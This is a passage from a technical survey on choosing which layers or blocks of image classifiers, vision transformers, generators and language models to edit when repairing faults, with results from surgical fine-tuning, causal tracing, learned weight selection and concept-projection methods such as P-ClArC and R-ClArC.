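Random choice is a weak baseline, though. If the same layer was best in four of the five ResNet-18s, always editing that layer would work as well as using the score. The appendix doesn't list the best layers, so readers can't check whether this was the case. It also doesn't report how much worse the repair was when the score ranked the wrong layer first.

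The score could also shorten a sweep. Editing the three highest-ranked layers and keeping the best would have found the right layer in 11 of the 12 networks. For the ResNet-34s, that means three edits instead of 16. The saving matters mainly for deep networks or when there are many faults to correct.

### Surgical fine-tuning

Research on fine-tuning had already linked the best layer to the type of problem. Lee, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Surgical Fine-Tuning Improves Adaptation to Distribution Shifts*, trained a classifier on one set of images and then adapted it to a different set with a small amount of labelled data. They fine-tuned one block of layers at a time, left the others unchanged, and compared the results with fine-tuning the whole network. They sorted most of their tests into three types:

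- In input-level shifts, the images themselves change, for example through blur or noise. Tuning the first block worked best.
- In feature-level shifts, the classes stay the same but contain new subgroups, such as different kinds of vegetable. A middle block worked best.
- In output-level shifts, the relation between features and labels changes. This includes spurious correlations that no longer hold. Tuning the last layer worked best.

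A two-layer network shows why the right layer to change depends on how the data has changed. Let the network's output be vᵀφ(Bx), where B is the first layer, v is the last, and φ sets negative numbers to zero. If a corruption turns every image x into Ax, and A is invertible, replacing B with BA⁻¹ cancels it exactly, because BA⁻¹Ax = Bx. Replacing only the last layer may not work, since the old first layer can discard information needed to compute the correct outputs from the corrupted images. If instead every correct output changes sign, replacing v with −v is enough. If all the numbers in v are positive, no change to the first layer can produce a negative output.

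Lee and colleagues also damaged known parts of a network. They took a ResNet-26 trained on CIFAR-10, added random noise to the weights of one block, and tried to restore accuracy by tuning each part in turn:

| Part tuned | Noise in first block | Noise in second block | Noise in third block | Noise in last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First block | 92.5% | 27.7% | 27.2% | 37.4% |
| Second block | 68.8% | 92.6% | 46.6% | 61.0% |
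| Third block | 48.0% | 59.7% | 92.1% | 92.0% |
| Last layer | 33.7% | 34.8% | 62.0% | 91.8% |
| Whole network | 87.8% | 91.9% | 92.0% | 91.3% |

Tuning the damaged part restored accuracy to about 92 percent in every case. Tuning any other single part did much worse, except that tuning the third block repaired noise in the last layer equally well. So even knowing exactly where the fault is doesn't always identify a single best part to tune.

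To avoid trying every block, Lee and colleagues tested a rule based on gradients. For each set of weights, they divided the size of the gradient by the size of the weights, and gave sets with larger ratios higher learning rates. The table compares this rule with trying every block and choosing the best on validation images:

| Shift | Whole network | Best block, found by trying | Gradient rule |
|---|---|---|---|
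| Input: corrupted CIFAR-10 | 79.9% | 82.8% | 81.4% |
| Input: corrupted ImageNet | 50.7% | 51.6% | 51.2% |
| Feature: Living-17 | 92.8% | 93.2% | 93.5% |
| Feature: Entity-30 | 79.3% | 81.2% | 80.6% |
| Output: CIFAR-10 with relabelled classes | 85.9% | 93.8% | 87.7% |
| Output: Waterbirds | 88.0% | 89.9% | 88.0% |
| Output: CelebA | 82.2% | 86.2% | 82.2% |

On average, trying every block gained 2.8 points over tuning the whole network, while the gradient rule gained 0.8. On Waterbirds and CelebA, the two tests with spurious correlations, the rule gained nothing. A large gradient evidently doesn't guarantee that a layer is the right one to change.

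The three types are only a rough guide to where to edit, because in these experiments the network learned to handle a whole new set of images, while a rewrite changes its response to one concept. The advantage of tuning a single block on corrupted CIFAR-10 images also shrank as the amount of labelled data increased.

### Why the deepest layer doesn't always win

The varied results in ResNet-18 don't contradict the VGG16 comparison, in which rewriting worked better at deeper layers. That comparison averaged many edits, some of which may have worked better at shallower layers.

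The faults also differ in how much their appearance varies. Snow can have many textures and levels of brightness, so a network may need many layers to represent it as one thing. A logo has fixed shapes and colours, which earlier layers may already distinguish. An edit that only targets the same logo could therefore work at an earlier layer, while one meant to work on new textures and classes may need a later one.

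A backdoor doesn't fit neatly into the types that Lee and colleagues described. It adds a pattern to the image, which suggests repairing an early layer, and ties that pattern to a wrong label, which suggests repairing a late one. Either might work, depending on where the network combines the parts of the logo and where it connects them to the label. That could be why the best layer differed between networks.

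The two papers on spurious correlations use "last layer" for different layers, which helps explain why their results seem to disagree. Lee and colleagues got their best Waterbirds result by tuning the fully connected layer that turns finished features into class scores. Yang, Akhtar and colleagues did better with an adaptive repair than with a repair of the last convolutional layer. Tuning the fully connected layer can reduce the weight given to background features, while rewriting the convolutional layer is meant to change the features themselves. Lee and colleagues also had training images in which birds and backgrounds were balanced, which made it easier for the fully connected layer to learn which features to ignore.

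The looser accuracy budgets may have helped earlier layers too, which repeating the eight-layer sweep at several budgets would show.

### Locating a fact and editing it

In language models, where a fact is stored has proved a poor guide to where to edit it. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) used causal tracing to locate 652 facts in GPT-J, a language model with six billion parameters. This method, which researchers also use on text-to-image models, adds noise to the subject of a sentence, restores the original activations at a few neighbouring layers, and measures how far the probability of the right answer recovers. They then used a rank-one edit to make the model give a false answer. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7 percent of the variation in the edit's success, and adding the tracing result raised this to only 94.8 percent. Hase and colleagues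 suggested that an edit at one layer can override information the model has gathered at others, so many layers could store a fact even if only some do. They tested only short factual prompts and two models.

The score for image classifiers is more likely to predict where an edit will work, because researchers designed it around the edit's effect and checked it against actual edits. But they did not test whether the score adds anything to knowing which layer usually works best in a given network. Hase and colleagues did run that test for causal tracing.

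Later work on language models suggests that such a default can be hard to improve on. Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026), in *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them*, compared editing each fact at its own best layer with editing all of them at a single layer. On one set of edits in LLaMA2-7B, accuracy was 96.91 percent with the best layer for each fact and 96.67 percent with the single layer. They could find a good default from a small sample of edits, or estimate it from gradients for the old and new answers. In GPT-2 XL, layers chosen by their gradient score gave overall results that were 1.94 percent better on average than those from layers chosen by causal tracing.

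How well causal tracing predicts where edits will succeed may depend on the model. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.98 between tracing effects and editing success across the layers of one model, LLaDA. In another, Dream, the correlation was only 0.33, because edits worked over a much wider range of layers than tracing indicated.

Datta and colleagues also found that the best layer depended mainly on the model and much less on the data. If this holds for image classifiers, some of the variation in the eight-layer sweep came from the separately trained networks rather than from the faults. Planting several faults in one network and sweeping its layers for each would test this. If the same layer were best for every fault, one sweep per network would be enough, and there would be little need to predict the layer for each fault.

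## Choosing which blocks of a vision transformer to edit

Yang and colleagues wanted to correct a vision transformer's mistake on one image and have the correction carry over to similar images, without changing other predictions. They needed only the image and its correct label, whereas rewriting a rule as Santurkar and colleagues did requires knowing which concept caused the mistake, where it is in the image and which familiar concept should replace it. Yang and colleagues first chose a group of blocks and then selected individual weights inside it.

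### Ten groups of three blocks

They ran the search on ViT-B/16, which has 12 blocks, using 100 photographs of volleyball that the model had classified as basketball. For each photograph, they fine-tuned the feedforward networks of three consecutive blocks at a time: blocks 1 to 3, then 2 to 4, and so on up to 10 to 12. They did the same with the attention layers, for a total of 20 locations.

Editing the feedforward networks in blocks 8 to 10 gave the best trade-off between generalization and specificity. Editing attention did more damage to unrelated predictions. The number of weights doesn't explain the extra damage, because each block has about 2.4 million weights in its attention layer and 4.7 million in its feedforward network. The learning rate might explain some of it. Yang and colleagues list only one rate for fine-tuning this model, and a rate that suits feedforward networks may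 be too high for attention.

The last blocks might be a worse place to edit because the model classifies the image from the class token alone. Changes that the last feedforward network makes to the patch vectors therefore never reach the prediction. Changes to the patches in blocks 8 to 10 can still reach the class token through attention in later blocks. Yang and colleagues did not test this explanation.

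*A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers* (2026) points to a similar depth. It compares transformers fine-tuned on blurred or noisy images with the original model, and finds that the best of them start to give the correct class a higher probability than the original does in a mid-to-late layer. But a change to an early layer's weights may show its effect only in later layers, so this doesn't establish which layers contain the useful changes.

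The search also doesn't identify a single best block, because the group of blocks 8 to 10 shares two blocks with each neighbouring group, and Yang and colleagues report no tests of single blocks.

### Learning which weights to change

The three feedforward networks contain about 14 million weights, or 16.5 percent of the model. Training all of them on one image can lead to overfitting, so Yang and colleagues trained a second network, called a hypernetwork, to choose a subset for each mistake. Real mistakes are expensive to collect, so they used artificial ones:

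1. Paste a patch from one photograph onto another. The patch is 48 to 128 pixels wide in an image 224 pixels wide, so it covers 5 to 33 percent of the picture and tends to change the model's prediction.
2. Use the hypernetwork to give each candidate set of weights a score between 0 and 1, based on the model's features for the altered image.
3. Fine-tune the three feedforward networks for five steps to bring the prediction back to what it was for the original photograph. Multiply each weight's change by its score.
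4. Adjust the hypernetwork to reduce both the remaining gap in the prediction and the total of the scores.

The hypernetwork's training therefore minimizes

KL(p ‖ p′) + λ Σ mᵢ

p is the set of class probabilities the unedited model gives the original photograph, and p′ is the set the edited model gives the altered one. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two sets are identical. Each mᵢ is a score, and λ determines how strongly training penalizes high scores.

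The penalty limits how many weights change. It is also the only protection for unrelated images, because no term in the objective measures the edit's effect on them. The rewriting method instead uses statistics of ordinary images to determine which inputs its update should affect.

Each score covers a row or column of 768 weights, so the editor chooses among 18,432 scores instead of 14 million weights. To correct a real mistake, the editor sets a threshold ρ and fine-tunes only the weights that score at least ρ, this time using the correct label. At ρ = 0, all the weights in the three networks can change. Raising ρ preserves more unrelated predictions but corrects fewer similar images. Varying λ made little difference in the experiments, so ρ is the more useful control.

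When the hypernetwork selected 5 percent of the weights, its selections overlapped much more for two images with the same kind of mistake than for two with different kinds. But even the lower overlaps seem far above chance. The colour scale in Yang and colleagues' chart starts at an intersection over union of 0.3, while two random selections of this size would score about 0.03. The hypernetwork therefore probably selects many of the same weights whatever the mistake.

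### A benchmark of similar mistakes

To find mistakes for testing, Yang and colleagues collected photographs from Flickr and compared their model's predictions with those of a stronger model. They kept the photographs on which the two disagreed most, and two of the researchers checked the labels. This gave them 2,354 photographs in 16 groups, such as 155 ambulances classified as minibuses and 75 bananas classified as grocery stores. They added two groups of AI-generated images: 860 oil paintings and 1,092 images of objects under stage lighting.

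To measure generalization, the model was edited on one image and tested on the rest of that image's group, and this was repeated for every image. The 123 volleyball photographs alone give 15,006 pairs of edited and tested images. Specificity was measured by how many of the 2,071 borderline images the edited model still classified correctly.

Within each group of photographs, every image has the same correct label and the same wrong one, so an edit that only raised the score for "volleyball" could do well on generalization. The specificity test might not reveal the damage, because its 2,071 images include only about two for each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, too few to show whether the model still recognizes basketball. The generated images are a harder test because they include oil paintings of 22 classes and stage-lit objects from 32, so a correction must carry over to other classes.

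Most methods corrected nearly 100 percent of the images they edited. They differed in their side effects and in how well the corrections generalized:

| Method | Where it edits | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Learned selection | Chosen weights in the feedforward networks of blocks 8–10 | Best trade-off |
| T-Patcher | One added neuron in the last feedforward network | Generalization varied noticeably between edits |
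| ROME | Second layer of the last feedforward network | Transferred poorly from language models |
| KE and MEND | Feedforward networks of blocks 10–12 | Low specificity on photographs, poor generalization on generated images |
| LoRA | Low-rank changes to attention in all blocks | Good specificity, poor generalization |

Yang and colleagues published these results as curves and did not give exact scores. Both axes run from 60 to 95 percent for photographs. For generated images, the generalization axis starts lower, at 45 percent for oil paintings and 30 percent for stage lighting.

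The comparison doesn't separate the effect of the method from the effect of the location. The learned selection edited blocks 8 to 10, which had done best in the search, while T-Patcher, ROME, KE and MEND edited later blocks and might have done better in those three. Yang and colleagues also compared the learned selection with KN and SPT, which choose weights by their gradients. With similar numbers of weights changed, the learned selection gave the better trade-off, which is stronger evidence that learning the selection helps.

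The benchmark also doesn't include fine-tuning of the whole model. Its "fine-tuning" method trains only the feedforward networks in blocks 8 to 10, so it is the same as the learned selection with a threshold of zero.

### Other mistakes and other models

Yang and colleagues edited blocks 8 to 10 for all 18 groups, although they had chosen those blocks based on a single confusion between two classes. Their results show that edits there can correct many kinds of mistake, but don't show that these blocks are the best for each kind. Correcting a jeep mistaken for a half-track may require editing different blocks than correcting a misclassified oil painting of a wine bottle.

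They repeated the benchmark on a smaller transformer, ViT-S/16, using only the 65 percent of photographs that it misclassified before editing. The learned selection again gave the best trade-off, but they reported no new search over blocks. They left convolutional networks and Swin Transformers, a different design of vision transformer, to future work.

The choice of blocks 8 to 10 is therefore a reasonable starting point for ViT-B/16 but needs checking on any other task.

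The best location also depends on how much of the old behaviour the editor wants to keep. *Editing Pre-trained Vision Models for Multi-granularity Adaptation*, a doctoral thesis from City University of Hong Kong (2025), recommends a different location for each of three goals. It uses the learned selection of weights to correct single mistakes and edits selected cross-attention modules to remove a concept from an image generator. To adapt a model to a new task, it trains the whole model, because the model does not need to preserve its performance on the old task.

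### Attention as a place to edit

In *Model Editing for Vision Transformers*, Huang, Zhao and Huang (2025) reached a different conclusion about attention, finding that it influences a vision transformer's predictions more strongly than the feedforward networks do. An attention layer consists of several heads, which gather information from the patches in parallel. Their method finds the heads most responsible for a wrong prediction and removes the corresponding features. It then applies a learned projection to the image's features to protect unrelated predictions. They report better generalization and specificity than earlier methods.

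The two studies are compatible. If attention strongly influences predictions, retraining an entire attention layer could easily disturb unrelated images, while removing the contribution of a few heads could correct a mistake with less damage. LoRA's low-rank changes to attention preserved specificity, which suggests that the form of the edit also matters. The poor results from fine-tuning all of attention are therefore not a reason to rule out editing it in other ways.

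Attention can also be a good place to train a model for a new task. *APLA* (2025) compared the parts of a vision transformer and found that tuning only the projection that combines the heads' outputs worked best, better even than fine-tuning the whole model. But adapting to a new task doesn't require the model to keep its old predictions, so the result is only weak evidence about specificity.

### Choosing blocks separately for each error

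In *X-Edit*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) chose the blocks to edit separately for each error instead of using a fixed group. They worked with medical images and located each error by causal tracing, the method that Hase and colleagues had tested on language models. They added noise to the image's patch vectors, restored the outputs of the feedforward networks one at a time, and edited the three networks whose restored outputs did most to recover the correct label.

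X-Edit protects other images more directly than the learned selection does. For each edited layer, it collects the class token's features from 500 correctly classified images and allows only weight changes that don't respond to them. If K₀ contains these features as columns, the method multiplies the weight change ΔW by a projection P such that

ΔWPK₀ = 0

In a model with 768 numbers per vector, 500 images can take up at most 500 directions, which leaves at least 268 for the edit.

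Liu and colleagues describe this as a mathematical guarantee, but it covers only the class token's features. The same weights also process the patch vectors, so an edit can change those vectors too. Attention in a later block can carry the changes into the class token.

They compared X-Edit with fine-tuning and with the learned selection of Yang and colleagues. Fine-tuning corrected every error in the tests below, but often at a high cost in accuracy:

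| Images | Accuracy lost (points): fine-tuning | Learned selection | X-Edit | Errors fixed: learned selection | X-Edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blood cells | 0.94 | 3.27 | 0.36 | 12 of 14 | 14 of 14 |
| Skin lesions | 4.04 | 28.38 | 1.00 | 77 of 93 | 92 of 93 |
| Retinas | 3.50 | 9.25 | 0.50 | 27 of 38 | 38 of 38 |
| Liver fibrosis, first task | 29.79 | 33.33 | 5.68 | 6 of 11 | 11 of 11 |
| Liver fibrosis, second task | 56.74 | 0.00 | 4.25 | 1 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

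The learned selection did much worse here than on its own benchmark. One reason may be that Yang and colleagues designed it to correct one image at a time, while these losses appear to accumulate over all the errors in a set. However, correcting the same errors by fine-tuning reduced accuracy less in four of the five tests. The liver results are less certain because each test set has only 141 images.

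X-Edit's advantage doesn't show that causal tracing found the best blocks, because X-Edit also computes its weight changes differently. Liu and colleagues report no comparison with a fixed group such as blocks 8 to 10, or with randomly chosen blocks. The language-model results are a reason to make that comparison before relying on tracing. Liu and colleagues did vary the number of edited layers on another set of medical images, and found that editing more layers fixed more errors but reduced accuracy further.

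Faults can also be harder to locate in a transformer than in many convolutional networks. When Li and colleagues asked an agent to diagnose planted faults, it missed some in ViT-B/16 that lowered accuracy by one to three points. Many convolutional networks store the typical mean and spread of their activations from training, which an agent can compare with the current values. ViT-B/16 has no such record, but when they supplied reference statistics, the agent no longer missed these faults.

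### Editing the classifier head

Yang and colleagues left the classifier head unchanged. This final layer turns the class token's features into class scores. Ropinski and Kranz (2026), in *Training Vision Models for LLM-Driven Weight-Space Programming*, report that in a preliminary study their agents made more than 90 percent of their changes in the classifier head. The agents could change any weight in the network but had no access to gradients.

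These edits usually increased the weights of certain features for the wanted class and decreased the weights of the same features for the old class. The agents picked the features that differed most between the images to be corrected and a set of reference images. Such an edit needs no gradients, which may be why the agents favoured it, but it can only use distinctions that the model's final features already contain.

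Ropinski and Kranz therefore trained networks to make such edits easier. At each training step, they simulated an edit to the head and tested it on new images of the same concept and on unrelated images. They then adjusted all the network's weights to improve the result and discarded the simulated edit. For ViT-B/16 on the Waterbirds images, this raised the average net score for an edit from 0.50 to 0.74 with OpenAI's language model GPT-6 Astra, and from 0.33 to 0.76 with Claude Opus 5.5. Training can thus make a chosen layer easier to edit, but they simulated edits only at the head and did not test whether this would help in blocks 8 to 10.

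## Removing a concept from a layer's activations

The edits described so far changed a network's weights. An operator can instead delete a concept from one layer's activations each time the model runs. This suits concepts that the model should ignore, such as watermarks or the coloured patches in skin photographs, because deletion needs no replacement value. But it also removes other information that those activations represented, and how much it removes depends on the layer.

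### Zeroing units and projecting out a direction

The simplest way to remove a concept is to set chosen units to zero at every position in the feature map. This works cleanly if the concept has its own units and zero is a normal value for them. Many layers turn negative numbers into zero, so a zero there means only that the unit's pattern is absent. In a layer without that step, a unit's usual value might be 3, and a zero would give later layers an input they rarely received in training. Setting the unit to its average over images without the concept avoids this.

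Often a concept is spread over many units, each of which also responds to other things. Projection therefore treats the concept as a direction. Let h be the layer's activation vector, u a vector of length 1 in the concept's direction, and m the concept's neutral level. The new activations are

h′ = h − (u·h − m)u

The concept's level is the dot product u·h, which measures how strongly the concept is present. The projection sets this level to m for every image and leaves everything perpendicular to u unchanged. With u = (0.6, 0.8), h = (5, 5) and m = 2, the level is 7, so the projection subtracts 5u = (3, 4) and leaves (2, 1), which has a level of 2. Zeroing one unit is the special case in which u points along that unit and m = 0.

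The formula also raises the level of any image that starts below m. An image without the concept stays unchanged only if its level is exactly m. In *Reactive Model Correction*, Bareeva, Dreyer and colleagues (2024) trace this to projection's assumption that all other concepts lie perpendicular to u, so that images without the concept don't vary along u. They note that real networks rarely satisfy this assumption.

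Removing several concepts one after another can also fail if their directions overlap, because removing the second can put back some of the first. Bareeva and colleagues give a version of the formula that removes all the directions at once.

### Finding the direction

To find u, an experimenter runs images with and without the concept through the network up to the chosen layer. The experimenter can then train a linear probe, a classifier that separates the two groups by a weighted sum of the activations, and use its weights as u. Alternatively, u can be the average activations of the images with the concept minus the average activations of those without it. A sparse autoencoder can also supply directions. The neutral level m is usually the average level of the images without the concept.

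A probe that detects a concept well can still give a poor direction for removing it. Suppose the concept adds 1 to the first of two features, and the brightness of the background adds the same random amount b to both. The concept's true direction is (1, 0), but the best probe has weights proportional to (1, −1), because subtracting the second feature cancels the background and perfectly separates images with the concept from those without it. Projecting out the probe's direction turns (1 + b, b) into (0.5 + b, 0.5 + b), which leaves half of the concept in the first feature and adds the same amount to the second.

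Bareeva and colleagues found such a gap in ResNet-18 models. They added an artifact (an irrelevant object or mark) to images and recorded how the activations changed. They then compared this change with the directions from a probe and from a "pattern" method, which for two groups amounts to subtracting one group's average from the other's. A cosine similarity of 1 would mean that the direction matched the change.

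| Artifact | Images used to find the direction | Averages | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green box beside computer-generated birds | Pairs with and without the box | 0.824 | 0.101 |
| Green box beside computer-generated birds | Ordinary dataset images | 0.563 | 0.042 |
| Light reflection on skin photographs | Pairs with and without the reflection | 0.617 | 0.343 |
| Light reflection on skin photographs | Ordinary dataset images | 0.469 | 0.328 |

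If the similarity is c, projecting out u leaves √(1 − c²) of the change's length. That is about 57 percent for the best direction in the table and over 99 percent for the probe's direction from the same images. Some of the remainder isn't the artifact, because a green box can also change the activations by hiding part of the image, such as a bird's beak. But projecting out the probe's direction would evidently remove very little of the box.

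### Reading a concept and using it

Even a perfect probe at some layer doesn't show that the network uses the concept there. Suppose removing the concept's direction u changes the activations from h to h′. If the next layer multiplies the activations by a matrix W and Wu = 0, then Wh′ = Wh for every image, so the removal has no effect on the output. *GAN Dissection* (Bau et al.) makes a similar point about generators. A layer from which the generator computes the whole image must contain information about every visible object, so finding that information there is little evidence of how the layer encodes it.

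In their 2020 study, Bau and colleagues found that the activation of a single unit in layer 5 of the kitchen generator predicted with 78.2 percent accuracy whether the finished image would contain a large window. But large windows also appeared when that unit was inactive, and the researchers suggest that other units could produce them.

To find out whether a network uses a concept, an experimenter has to change the concept's level and observe the output. One version of this test takes little compute and calculates how fast a class score would change with a small step along u. Anders, Weber and colleagues (2019), in *Finding and Removing Clever Hans*, used concept directions to check whether a model was sensitive to a suspected artifact. Removing the concept entirely would reveal effects that a small step can miss.

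### Removal that comes too early or too late

A hypothetical classifier that separates wolves from huskies shows how removing a concept can fail in either an early or a late layer. Its early layer has three features, each 0 or 1: white surfaces, bluish shadows and a long muzzle. The middle layer combines the first two into a snow feature, which is 1 if either is present. The late layer adds the snow and muzzle features to get a wolf score, and the model classifies the image as a wolf if the score is at least 1. It therefore misclassifies huskies in snow.

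The experimenter tries to remove snow at each layer. At the early layer, she finds the direction from pictures of flat, sunlit snow without shadows, so the direction contains only the white feature. The table shows the resulting wolf scores for snow scenes with both white surfaces and shadows, and for grass scenes with neither.

| Image | No removal | Early removal | Middle removal | Late removal |
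|---|---|---|---|---|
| Husky on grass | 0 | 0 | 0 | m |
| Husky in snow | 1 | 1 | 0 | m |
| Wolf on grass | 1 | 1 | 1 | m |
| Wolf in snow | 2 | 2 | 1 | m |

Removing snow at the early layer changes nothing, because the middle layer rebuilds it from the shadows. Removing the shadows as well would correct the husky's classification, but in a larger network it would also impair recognition of other things with white surfaces or blue shadows. Removal at the late layer fails because the only number left combines snow and muzzle, so setting it to a neutral level m gives every image the same score. With snow removed at the middle layer, all four images are classified correctly.

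A real late layer has hundreds of features, so the loss is rarely total. If a class score is a·h, where a holds the weights of the final layer, projecting just before that layer changes the score by

−(a·u)(u·h − m)

The factor a·u is the concept's influence on the class. It scales the drop in score for every image, so removing the concept lowers the score of any real wolf whose features extend along u, whether or not the image contains snow.

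A removed concept can also return through a skip connection or the class token, the same routes that let it bypass a rewrite. In a ResNet block, the removal therefore has to come after the skip connection is added to the output of the convolutions.

The two failures need different tests. To test for rebuilding, an experimenter can train a new probe at each later layer after the removal and see whether the concept is detectable again, ideally also checking that the model's predictions still depend on the concept. To test for lost class evidence, the experimenter can measure accuracy on images of the affected class that never contained the concept. A sweep over layers needs both tests, and a new u and m at every layer.

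*GAN Dissection* traced how inserting a concept, rather than removing one, changes later layers. Bau and colleagues switched on door units at layer 4 of a generator of church images and measured how far each later layer's features moved relative to their usual size. The change grew until about layer 12, and by the end of the network it was larger when the door was near a building than when it was near trees or sky. The same measurement after a removal could show at which layer the concept comes back.

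### Units in a scene classifier

Bau and colleagues repeated their ski-resort experiment for all 365 scene classes, again zeroing units in the last convolutional layer of VGG-16. For each class, they ranked the 512 units by how much removing each one reduced accuracy on training images, then tested the removals on other images. Removing a class's 20 most important units lowered the network's accuracy at distinguishing that class from all the others to 53.0 percent on average, barely better than guessing. Keeping only those 20 units reduced accuracy by just 3.6 points.

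So a few units at this layer carry most of the evidence for a class, but the network also uses them for other classes. Removing the ski-resort units lowered accuracy over all classes by 0.7 points. Failing to recognize one class in 365 at all would lower it by at most 0.27 points, so more than half of the loss fell on other classes. Units that detect snow, mountains and trees are presumably useful for many outdoor scenes.

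*Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) cites an earlier finding that removing units selective for one class reduces overall accuracy no more than removing other units. Such a unit can still matter greatly to its class, because losing one class among hundreds barely changes overall accuracy.

### Objects in generated scenes

Bau and colleagues zeroed the 20 units that best matched trees in a generator of church images. The units were in layer 4, near the start of the network, where the feature maps have only 8 × 8 positions. Over 10,000 images, the area covered by trees fell by 53.3 percent. The buildings stayed, and walls and windows appeared where trees had hidden them, evidently because the layer had represented more of the building than the original image showed.

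A unit that matches an object doesn't necessarily cause it, so *GAN Dissection* also selected units by their effect. Bau and colleagues scored a set of units by how much more of the object appeared when they forced the units on than when they forced them off. There are more than 10³⁵ ways to choose 20 units from 512, so they couldn't try every set. They gave every unit a strength between 0 and 1, adjusted the strengths by gradient descent to increase the effect, and kept the 20 strongest units. Removing units chosen this way eliminated more trees than removing the units that matched trees best.

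In a generator of conference room images, zeroing 20 units removed most of the people, curtains or windows, depending on which units were zeroed. Tables and chairs became smaller and sparser but rarely disappeared. Windows were also hard to remove from bedrooms, and in some kinds of scene the generator replaced them with similar objects such as paintings. Bau and colleagues suggest that an object is hard to remove when the generator has learned that the scene must contain it, as with chairs in a conference room.

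Chairs in conference rooms might survive simply because some of their units remain, without any later layer having to rebuild them. Each experiment removed only 20 units, and some objects have far more. In a living-room generator, 65 units at layer 4 matched sofas, so removing 20 would leave 45. Removing more units, or probing the later layers, would help to separate the two explanations.

Zeroing also repaired faulty images. A person needed about ten minutes to look through the images that activated each unit most and pick out 20 units at layer 4 that produced visible defects. Zeroing these units improved the Fréchet inception distance to real photographs from 43.16 to 27.14, while zeroing 20 random units left it at 43.17. Human judges preferred the repaired image in 72.4 percent of comparisons. The comparison with random units is good evidence that the chosen units caused the defects. However,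 the researchers measured the distance on images that strongly activated the faulty units, so the gain for a typical image would be smaller.

### Watermarks in generated churches

*Rewriting a Deep Generative Model* compares zeroing with a rewrite on the same task. StyleGAN2 had learned to draw watermark text on some of its church images, either across the middle or along the bottom. Bau and colleagues marked the text in ten images and ranked units by how strongly they responded there relative to their usual variation. They then counted the visible watermarks in 1,000 generated images:

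| Intervention | Middle watermarks | Bottom watermarks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64 | 26 |
| 30 units zeroed | 0 | 6 |
| 60 units zeroed | 0 | 4 |
| Rank-one rewrite | 0 | 0 |

Zeroing 30 units removed all the middle text and most of the bottom text. Zeroing 60 removed only two more watermarks, a difference that could be due to chance, and began to distort the churches. The units further down the list apparently contributed more to the rest of the image than to the text.

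After the rewrite, none of 1,000 images had a watermark and little else had changed, although the true watermark rate could still be as high as about 0.3 percent. The rewrite also depended on zeroing, because its target was an image from which zeroing 30 units had removed the text. One likely reason it did better than zeroing is that its row vector can respond to a combination of features, while zeroing removes whole units. Projecting out a text direction would share that advantage, but Bau and colleagues didn't test it. They also don't name the layer they used for the watermarks, so the result can't show how depth affects removal.

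### Projection against spurious features

Anders and colleagues named their paper after Clever Hans, a horse in Berlin in the early 1900s that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its questioner's body language. A classifier does something similar when it recognizes a class by an artifact that happens to accompany it. They proposed two corrections:

- **P-ClArC** projects the artifact's direction out of a layer's activations and leaves the weights alone.
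- **A-ClArC** adds the artifact's signal to training examples of all classes and continues training. The artifact then no longer indicates any one class, so the model has to rely on other features.

Anders and colleagues report that these corrections significantly reduced models' reliance on artifacts in tests that included ImageNet and photographs of faces and skin lesions. They model the artifact at the layer where its representation is most distinct. This helps avoid layers that are too early, where the artifact hasn't yet separated from other patterns. It is less effective at avoiding layers that are too late, because an artifact can be easy to read from features that also contain the evidence for its class.

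*Attribution-Guided Model Rectification of Unreliable Neural Network Behaviors* tested both corrections in 2026 on networks that had learned to associate a logo with one class. Each correction used 20 clean images, while the last-layer rewrite used one. The table gives accuracy over all classes and on the affected class without and with the logo:

| Dataset and method | All classes | Affected class, no logo | Affected class, logo | Gap (points) |
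|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, uncorrected | 94.00% | 94.42% | 100.00% | 5.58 |
| CIFAR-10, P-ClArC | 88.29% | 16.89% | 17.12% | 0.23 |
| CIFAR-10, A-ClArC | 92.41% | 76.77% | 79.34% | 2.57 |
| CIFAR-10, last-layer rewrite | 93.19% | 96.65% | 98.88% | 2.23 |
| ImageNet, uncorrected | 69.04% | 81.25% | 91.66% | 10.41 |
| ImageNet, P-ClArC | 66.84% | 8.32% | 10.91% | 2.59 |
| ImageNet, A-ClArC | 67.01% | 75.66% | 82.25% | 6.59 |
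| ImageNet, last-layer rewrite | 67.64% | 81.25% | 87.50% | 6.25 |

P-ClArC made the network fail on the class whether or not the logo was there, as happened with the wolves after late removal. This closed the gap, so P-ClArC would rank best of these methods if the gap were the only measure.

Judging by overall accuracy, the damage seems to have taken a different form in each dataset. CIFAR-10 has ten equally common classes, so a loss of 77.5 points in one of them should lower overall accuracy by about 7.8 points. It fell by only 5.7, so accuracy on the other classes probably rose a little, as it would if the network had largely stopped predicting the affected class. On ImageNet, overall accuracy fell by 2.2 points. Almost all of that loss came from other classes, because the affected class is one of 1,000 and can account for less than 0.1 points.

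One plausible cause is how the direction was found. In these datasets the logo appeared only on images of one class. If the images with the logo came from that class and the images without it came from many, the difference between the two groups would contain the class as well as the logo. Taking both groups from the same class, or using matched pairs, would avoid this. The paper doesn't report how the direction was computed or at which layer the projection was applied, so a poor direction and a poor layer are equally possible explanations.

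The researchers who made the comparison were also proposing a rival method, and they may not have tuned P-ClArC as carefully as their own. But the same kind of harm can also occur with INLP, another method that projects out concept directions. Bareeva and colleagues cite theoretical and experimental work which found that INLP can remove features a model needs for its task.

A-ClArC harmed the affected class much less, probably because the rest of the network could adapt during the additional training. On the skin photographs, it narrowed the gap between images with and without coloured patches to 5 points, almost as much as the last-layer rewrite, but it lowered accuracy on images without patches by 7 points.

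### Correcting only the images that need it

P-ClArC alters every image, including those without the artifact. Bareeva and colleagues illustrate the problem with a classifier that recognizes horses partly by the hurdles they jump over. The direction for hurdles overlaps with the one for stripes, so removing the hurdle direction from every image makes it harder to tell zebras from horses.

R-ClArC, a method by Bareeva and colleagues, applies the projection only when an image meets a condition. The model first processes the image normally. If the condition holds, the layers after the chosen one run again on the corrected activations. Bareeva and colleagues tested two conditions, that the model predicts a class associated with the artifact and that a detector finds the artifact. A correction could also depend on whether the artifact influenced the prediction, or on an expert's decision.

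They tested it on VGG16, ResNet-18 and EfficientNet-B0, using computer-generated birds with planted artifacts and skin photographs with natural ones such as band-aids and pen marks. They report that the conditions kept the models' reliance on artifacts low while reducing the harm from the correction.

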